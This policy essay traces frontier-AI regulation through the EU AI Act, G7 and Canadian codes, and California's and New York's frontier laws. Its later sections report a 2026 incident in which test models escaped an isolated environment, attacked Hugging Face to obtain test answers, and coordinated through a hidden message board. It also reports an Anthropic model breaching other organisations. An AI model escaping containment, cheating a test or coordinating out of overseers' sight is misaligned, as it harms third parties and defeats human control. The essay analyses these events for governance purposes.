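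Ministers barely knew the technology, so leaving the details until later was reasonable, but it also meant that nobody could tell OpenAI or Google what the law would require of them.

### Parliament's duties for foundation models

Parliament settled its position last, after the public had used ChatGPT for six months. Two committees approved a text in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, and the full Parliament adopted its version on 14 June by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. Parliament's version introduced the term "foundation model" for a model "trained on broad data at scale" that developers can adapt to many tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*.

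Developers of these models would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to register each model in an EU database before releasing it (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). Developers of models that generate text, images or sound would also have to tell people that AI made the content, design the model so that it does not produce illegal material, and publish a summary of the copyrighted works used in training (European Parliament, *AI Act*). All these duties would apply to the model itself, however it was later used.

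The day after the vote, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) checked how far existing models met these demands. It graded ten providers on 12 requirements worth up to four points each. Bloom, an open model from Hugging Face, came first with 36 of 48 points, Tech Brew (2023) reported. PaLM 2 scored 27, GPT-4 25 and LLaMA 21. Copyright was one of the weakest areas.

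No model complied fully, but many of the missing points concerned disclosure. A company could have earned them by publishing what it already knew about its training data, computing power and test results. The duty to reduce risks would have been much harder to meet, because there was no agreed way to measure a risk to democracy or to decide when a developer had reduced it enough.

### The companies' open letter

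On 30 June more than 150 executives, including the heads of Siemens and Renault, asked the EU to revise the text, as Shin reported in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (2023). In their letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they warned that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". They expected that high compliance costs and legal risks would drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe, and thought that countries with the most powerful language models would gain a decisive advantage.

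Meta's Yann LeCun and all three founders of Mistral AI, which had not yet released a model, signed. Philipp Hacker, the law professor who had complained in March of a race to regulate, also signed.

The signatories accepted more regulation than the press coverage suggested. They wanted developers to take proper care, label AI-generated content and test new models for safety before release, and called these "requirements that must be enforced". But they thought the law should state only broad principles, which an expert EU body would apply and adapt as the risks became clearer.

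The Act's history supports their worry about rigid rules, since the Commission's draft had become outdated in under two years. But under their alternative, companies would not have known their duties until the new body existed and had written them. The letter also gave no estimate of what Parliament's rules would cost, so legislators had no figure to weigh against the benefits.

### Three governments oppose a stricter tier

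Representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text. They had settled on a tiered approach, with stricter controls for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. On 7 November Spain, which was chairing the Council's work, proposed that the Commission alone should supervise compliance with these controls. Under the proposal, the Commission could demand access to a model during an investigation, and developers of "high-impact" models would have to run adversarial tests, as Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes.

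France, Germany and Italy objected less than two weeks later. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (France, Germany and Italy, 2023), they argued that risks come from the uses of AI and not from the technology. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and rejected the two tiers. They preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the principles the G7 had just published.

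The compulsory part of their scheme was a model card for each foundation model, listing details such as its number of parameters, intended uses, limits and red-teaming results. A governance body could check the cards and would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could add them later if developers kept breaking the transparency rules and did not correct the faults.

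Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to compete at the highest level in AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). France and Germany also had developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, which had lobbied against the stricter rules. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a technology industry association, supported limiting the duties to transparency. According to Commission data it cited, a firm of 50 employees might pay over €300,000 to bring a single AI-enabled product into compliance.

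That figure is weak evidence for exempting model developers. It is the cost to a small firm of selling a product, and that cost might rise if the developer of the underlying model had no duty to test or document it. The argument about uses works for a hiring tool, where an employer is responsible for the result. But a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack will ignore any rule about applications, so only the developer can take precautions. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that people would regard an Act without foundation models as "a historic failure".

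| Date | Text | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None specific to them |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk requirements, with details to follow |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Risk, registration and transparency duties for all foundation models |
| 7 November 2023 | Spanish proposal | Supervision by the Commission; adversarial tests for "high-impact" models |
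| November 2023 | Paper by France, Germany and Italy | Model cards and codes of conduct; no sanctions at first |
| 8 December 2023 | Political deal | Basic duties for all; further duties above 10²⁵ operations |

### The deal and its threshold

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. Under the agreed rules, developers of all general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer that publishes its model's weights under an open licence can skip most of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

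France, Germany and Italy failed to stop the two-tier rules, but they secured a role for codes. A developer can show that it complies with the law by following an approved code of practice, and it can be fined if it doesn't comply. Parliament kept duties for every model but accepted that only the largest would have to meet its broad requirement to reduce risks.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. The EU wanted to cover the strongest models already in use, and the Commission expected the EU threshold to include GPT-4 and probably Gemini. Llama 2's training had used far fewer operations than the threshold.

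Larger training runs soon brought open-weight models into the stricter tier. In July 2024 Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token gives:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The threshold creates only a presumption, and a developer can argue that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities despite its size. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the stricter tier based on its capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold as technology improves. These powers partly answer the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger, but the Commission has to notice a dangerous small model before it can reclassify it.

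### The AI Pact

Legislators still had to finish the text and adopt it formally, and the law gave companies time to prepare before its rules applied. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, had foreseen the delay and in May 2023 proposed an "AI Pact" under which companies would follow parts of the Act before they had to.

The Commission invited companies to express interest that November, but none signed until September 2024, after the Act had entered into force. More than 100 companies then signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Apple and Meta did not sign at first. Each signatory promised to adopt a strategy for governing AI and complying with the Act, identify which of its systems might count as high-risk, and teach its staff about AI. Over half made further promises, for example on human oversight or labelling deepfakes.

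The companies were to report publicly on their own progress, and the Commission set no penalty for failure. The Pact may have helped firms prepare for the Act, but it came too late as a response to the models of 2023. Its core promises concerned internal procedures more than the testing of powerful models.

### The G7 code

The G7 acted sooner. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. At their summit in Japan in May 2023, the leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order and two days before the Bletchley summit, they published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct that gives developers of the most advanced AI systems practical advice on following each principle.

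Eight of the code's eleven points closely match the eight promises that companies had made to the White House in July, from testing for dangerous capabilities to marking AI content and working on problems such as climate change. The other three concern:

- policies for governing AI and managing its risks, which companies should disclose
- international technical standards, which companies should help develop and adopt
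- training data, with protection for personal information and intellectual property

The code also declares some conduct unacceptable, such as deploying AI in ways that undermine democratic values or facilitate terrorism. It gives no tests for deciding when a company's conduct is unacceptable.

The G7 called on companies to follow the code but did not publish a list of signatories. Governments agreed on the text quickly because it left them free to regulate as they chose. That freedom also made the code useful to opposing camps. The EU could present it as a stopgap until the Act applied, while three weeks later France, Germany and Italy cited the G7 principles as a basis for using codes instead of binding rules.

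The G7 added a form of checking in February 2025, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting scheme. Companies answer the same questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security, transparency and content marking, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, but not Meta. Some of the other participants were small firms that do not train frontier models.

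The reports mainly describe a company's procedures, including whether it uses outside testers, who inside it handles incidents, and how it decides that a risk is too high. The questionnaire covers the whole organisation, so a company does not have to give test results for any particular model. When the OECD analysed the first reports in September 2025, it found that tools for marking AI-generated content were still uncommon outside some large companies.

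The OECD does not verify the answers, but publishing them in a common format makes companies easier to compare. A company can avoid the comparison by not filing a report.

### Canada's code and the bill it was meant to precede

Canada published its own voluntary code on 27 September 2023, while Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The code covers advanced generative AI and has six aims: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, and reliable performance.

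The code distinguishes between companies that develop a system and those that operate it, which suits a market where one company trains a model and hundreds sell services based on it. It also adds duties for systems open to the public. For example, the developer of a public system should describe the kinds of data used in training and offer a free way to detect the system's output, starting with sound and images. An operator should make sure nobody mistakes the system for a person.

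BlackBerry, Cohere, OpenText and Telus were among the first to sign the code, and the government counted more than 40 signatories by 2025. Cohere trains its own large language models, but most of the others mainly use or sell AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose releases had prompted the code, were not among the first signatories, so they did not have even a moral obligation to follow it. No authority checks whether signatories keep their promises.

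Tobi Lütke, head of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, refused to support the code because he thought Canada needed more builders, not more referees. That complaint is easy to overstate, since the code was voluntary and had no penalties, but a small firm might fear that customers would come to treat the promises as compulsory.

The bill would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left it to later regulations to define them, much as the Council had postponed its rules for general-purpose AI. In November 2023 the government proposed amendments that listed kinds of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose models. A parliamentary committee was still examining the bill in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and a suspension of Parliament that ended the bill.

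Evan Solomon, who became Canada's AI minister that May, said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. The code was meant to apply until a law took effect, but after the bill failed, there was no law to replace it.

### The Act in operation

The EU's law entered into force in August 2024. Its first bans applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August. Developers of models already on the market by then, including the models that forced lawmakers to rewrite the law, have until August 2027 to comply.

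The code of practice appeared in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must set out in advance which risks they will measure and what level of risk they will accept, and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the models.

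The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

For the first year, the AI Office could not penalise anyone. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information and access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher,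 as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes.

Britain's institute has no power to withdraw a model, and the White House promises did not create such a power. The Commission could stop a developer from distributing open weights in the EU, but it could not retrieve existing copies.

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has postponed much of the original law, including the rules for high-risk systems that were the core of the 2021 proposal. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these rules will apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added last, are already enforceable.

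From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission had to use another law for this problem in January 2026, when it opened an investigation of X's Grok tool under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

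The AI Office has few people for its new work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. The British institute employs about 100 people. The Office can also consult a panel of 60 outside experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped grade companies' safety policies for the Bletchley summit.

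### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and it asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions.

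The first serious test came that summer, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems and an Anthropic model entered those of three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On 9 October the expert panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

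*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing their replies. It has also asked whether the models attacked any organisations based in the EU.

Lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption lets developers experiment without treating every unfinished model as a product, and the argument for it is strongest when customers can't yet use the model. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

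The Commission's reading would better fit the purpose of the stricter tier. Developers in that tier must assess the danger of losing control of a model, and they must do much of that work before release. Hugging Face was not a customer for OpenAI's model but still needed protection from it. The tier's purpose is sensible, but it does not override the exemption's wording. If the companies challenge a fine, the EU's courts will have to decide how much the exemption covers.

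## How the responses compare, and what they could not do

Italy forced changes to ChatGPT within five months of its release. The EU agreed on rules for the kind of model behind it 373 days after the release, and gained the power to enforce them after 1,341 days. Most of the binding powers that governments used in 2023 concerned privacy or the content of chatbots' answers. For the dangers specific to frontier models, governments relied mainly on companies' promises. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to report on those dangers, but neither law lets the state delay a release or recall weights that a developer has published.

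### Nine responses side by side

Each delay in the table is the time from the release named beside it to the first public step of the response, unless the entry gives another end point.

| Response | Delay in days | Legal force | Companies covered | Information obtained | Effect on a product | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | 120 from ChatGPT | Binding | OpenAI | Answers about training data, partly published | ChatGPT closed for four weeks, then reopened with new notices and opt-outs | Fine annulled |
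| Other privacy regulators | 183 from ChatGPT, to Japan's warning | Mixed | Mainly OpenAI and Google | Written accounts of training | Bard's EU launch delayed; some new safeguards | Canada has ruled; the main Irish questions remain open |
| FTC demand | 121 from GPT-4, to the leak of the demand | Binding duty to answer | OpenAI | Not public | None known | No public ending; new demands sent in October |
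| Senators' letter on LLaMA | 102 from LLaMA | None | Meta | No published reply | None clearly due to the letter | No licensing law |
| White House promises | 129 from GPT-4 | None | Seven, later 16 | Whatever companies chose to publish or share | Hard to separate from existing plans | Still stand by their own terms |
| US executive order | 230 from GPT-4 | Binding duty to report | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Confidential reports | None known | Revoked |
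| Britain's testing | 90 from GPT-4, to the promise of access | None | Three at first | Test results, partly published | Some stronger safeguards, according to the testers | Testing continues; no AI statute |
| China's rules | 28 from GPT-4, to the draft | Binding once final | All providers of public chatbots in mainland China | Safety assessments and filings | No public launch without acceptance | In force |
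| EU law and G7 code | 373 from ChatGPT, to the EU deal | Code voluntary; law binding later | Developers of general-purpose models | Little in 2023; formal requests in 2026 | None known in 2023 | EU duties enforceable since August |

The ranking depends partly on where the count starts. China bans ChatGPT, so Ernie Bot may explain the Chinese draft better than GPT-4. The draft came 26 days after Ernie Bot's launch. Italy's order came ten days after the data leak that prompted the Garante's inquiry.

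The comparison of response times depends more on whether the count ends when a government announces a measure or when it applies it. China's draft rules were not binding, and the final rules took effect 154 days after GPT-4's release. Biden signed his order 230 days after the release, but the Commerce Department did not send its first survey until day 318. Italy's order applied as soon as OpenAI received it, which made it the first of these responses to change a product.

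Officials moved fastest when few people had to agree. The Garante's president signed the Italian order alone, and the two senators needed no vote to write to Meta. Each of these actions was directed at one company. China's internet regulator set binding rules for a whole industry within five months because it didn't need a vote of the legislature.

### Where the binding powers stopped

An agency could compel companies to do only what its existing law covered. The Garante could stop OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and the Chinese regulator could make companies filter political answers, but neither had a rule on how much help a chatbot may give someone making a pathogen. Governments dealt with that danger mostly through the promises companies made to the White House and Britain's voluntary tests. Biden's order was the main exception, but it only required companies to report on models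 above a threshold that almost none then reached.

Privacy regulators had compulsory powers because legislators had spent decades on privacy, while nobody had yet written a law about self-replicating software. This difference did not reflect how officials ranked the dangers. The countries at Bletchley warned of catastrophic harm but agreed on no limits.

Measures aimed at one company also depended on its cooperation or its presence in the market. OpenAI itself blocked Italian users, and the Garante later had to give up the case because OpenAI had set up a subsidiary in Ireland. Google answered Ireland's questions because it wanted to launch Bard in the EU. Meta had no such reason to satisfy the senators. The FTC depended less on cooperation because a US court could enforce its demand.

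Measures that rested on one administration were easy to undo. Biden's executive order lasted 448 days before Trump revoked it with a signature. The promises AI companies had made to the White House remained on paper, partly because nobody was enforcing them. Statutes are harder to undo because a legislature has to vote to change them, although legislators can also postpone their own rules, as the EU's did.

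Another weakness of US state laws is that Congress can override them. A bipartisan draft bill that has not been formally introduced would block state and local laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### What California and New York added

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

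Both laws use Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and they count later fine-tuning as well as the original training. They place their main duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. Like Biden's order, neither law would have covered the models that alarmed governments in 2023. The largest LLaMA model, for example, falls far below the threshold:

6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³

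The table compares the powers governments lacked in 2023 with the two laws. The California entries come from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York entries come from the amending bill published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

| Missing in 2023 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before release | Public report by the day of release; regular summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus registration of large developers | A guaranteed period for officials to examine a model |
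| Power to delay a release | None | None | Any way to hold back a dangerous model |
| Independent access | Large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | The same | A right for outsiders to test |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours; 24 hours for the same emergencies | Many serious incidents in which nobody is hurt |
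| Remedy for public weights | None | None | Copies that people have already downloaded |

Both laws also address a weakness of the White House promises. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful supervision, or escaping control.

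Under SB 53, the company still writes its own framework, so vague wording can protect it. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its framework.

California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer that counts as "large". New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states' penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

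### Notice and the power to delay

In 2023 no AI statute required OpenAI to notify a government before it released GPT-4. SB 53 requires a public report "before, or concurrently with" a release, so officials may learn of a new model at the same time as its customers.

Another duty may provide an earlier warning. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Companies often use a model internally before they sell it, so a summary could reveal a danger before the model is sold. But California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator must agree to any different schedule. A developer that has made no assessment also has nothing to summarise. Its framework must cover internal use, which reduces this gap but doesn't close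 it.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to controlling releases. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Counsel Stack, but Hochul and the legislature replaced it before it took effect. A court could have enforced that ban, but a judge would have had to decide how much risk is unreasonable, with few agreed tests to rely on.

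New York's current law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without an up-to-date disclosure statement, which names the company's owners, offices and contacts. The law requires no assessment of the model at that stage, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Registration gives the state someone to contact after an incident, and registered companies fund the office that supervises them. That office, part of the Department of Financial Services, has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November.

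A developer can choose to delay its own model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on its Astra model until stronger security was in place. Neither state could have ordered that pause under its frontier law.

### A test of incident reporting

These laws faced an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), researchers had confined the models to an isolated environment and turned off safeguards that normally block hacking. The models used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test.

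California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

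Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet parts of this definition but doubted that it met all of them. In August, a California official told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

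As Arnold and Llerena argue, the rule is backwards. It requires a report only if a model has deceived its developer or become more dangerous, but officials need a report to find out whether either has happened. Broader reporting could overwhelm a small office with reports of minor faults, which is a good reason to keep the first report short. SB 53 already requires little more than the date, a brief description and the reason the incident qualifies.

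New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because the state's law uses the same definition. However, its regulator can consider requiring more information after an incident, as well as other reports that promote safety. In both states, the public will learn less than officials, because the reports are exempt from public records laws and the states will publish only anonymised annual summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

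OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the breach within limits it set. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. They still learned a lot, including that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and some 700 had joined the attack. An auditor with a legal right of access could have asked what OpenAI knew in May.

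Neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Illinois, which passed a similar law in 2026, requires them from January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general. New York's law has no such protection, so officials there depend more on what companies tell them.

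### After the weights are public

Publishing weights counts as releasing a model under both laws, so a large developer above the threshold must first assess the risks under its framework. It must also publish a summary and explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft. These duties could prevent a careless release or a leak like LLaMA's.

The laws offer almost no help after a leak. Unauthorised access to weights must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a leak of a model far more powerful than LLaMA might not have to be reported. The laws also give officials no way to recall the copies.

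The only reliable remedy is to act before publication. To do that, a government would need the power to delay a release and a test good enough to justify the delay. Delaying a release would also keep the model from researchers who would have found its faults, which is the main drawback that defenders of open weights see.

### Whether the law had to lag

Some people saw early on that the EU's draft AI law covered too little. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sent the Commission 20 pages of comments on a early version, warning that its list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems. Before ChatGPT's release, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, argued that the law must cover general-purpose models. This history only partly supports Svenja Hahn, a member of the European Parliament, who said in late 2023 that "we will always be lagging behind the speed of technology,"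 according to Deccan Herald.

"Lag" also covers several different problems. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, distinguishes four: a new technology may need special rules, create doubt about how existing rules apply, fall wrongly inside or outside their scope, or make them obsolete. The GDPR applied to ChatGPT from the start, though regulators were unsure what it required of training data. The EU's draft AI Act had the wrong scope. Only the dangerous capabilities of frontier models clearly needed special rules, and the law did lag behind them.

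Those rules can become outdated even if they are written quickly. The Carnegie Endowment describes critics' fear that a fixed compute threshold would eventually cover routine models and miss smaller, more efficient ones that were dangerous. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend new definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### Acting too early or too late

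David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

Training on web text fits his account well, because the whole industry already depended on scraping by the time regulators in British Columbia and Alberta ruled against it in 2026.

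Those who favoured regulatory restraint in 2023 stressed that officials could not reliably measure a model's dangers, and that a licensing law might fix poor tests in place for years. Eight members of Congress made a related argument in 2024 against SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier law, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

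Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face breach that "the critics were wrong". He believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The breach shows that the danger was real by 2026, but not that the bill would have prevented the incident. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

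Uncertainty in 2023 was a good reason to avoid detailed limits on models, but not to avoid collecting evidence. The reports that the Commerce Department later proposed would have taken companies little time and might have shown whether stricter rules were needed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way out of this "evidence dilemma" because it requires companies to disclose their practices and lets officials check them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point. The argument works only if the reports cover the important events, and they did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

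Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can later correct. By that standard, governments could more safely wait to act on ChatGPT, which OpenAI can alter at any time, than on models with public weights. In practice, they did less about models with public weights. The delay may have done little harm at first if, as Dario Amodei told the Senate, the open models of 2023 posed limited risks, but that reasoning weakens each time a developer publishes the weights of a more capable model.

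### Informal pressure and accountability

Legal scholars disagree about whether governments should use warnings and negotiation in place of rules. Tim Wu defended the practice in *Agency Threats* (2011) for rapidly changing industries, where the facts behind a formal rule may soon be outdated. Derek Bambauer objected in *Against Jawboning* (2015) that officials can use informal threats to control online speech at or beyond the limits of their authority, with few of the checks that apply to formal action.

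The White House promises illustrate both views. Microsoft president Brad Smith said the administration asked four companies to propose their own safeguards, according to Deccan Herald. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo returned Microsoft's suggestions with instructions to add more. Smith called the method "brilliant" because it avoided impractical ideas from officials. The method also let the companies write the first draft of their own obligations. The public had no formal chance to comment, and no court could review the result.

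Informal action can be more open to the public than compulsory action. Blumenthal and Hawley published their full letter to Meta, so anyone could judge their questions and notice the company's silence. The compulsory demands from the FTC and the Commerce Department gave the public much less to judge.

Informal requests are a more serious problem when they carry an undisclosed threat, as Adam Thierer suspected the senators' letter did. The export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 made such threats more credible. A developer that gives in to a threat without a written order has little to challenge in court.
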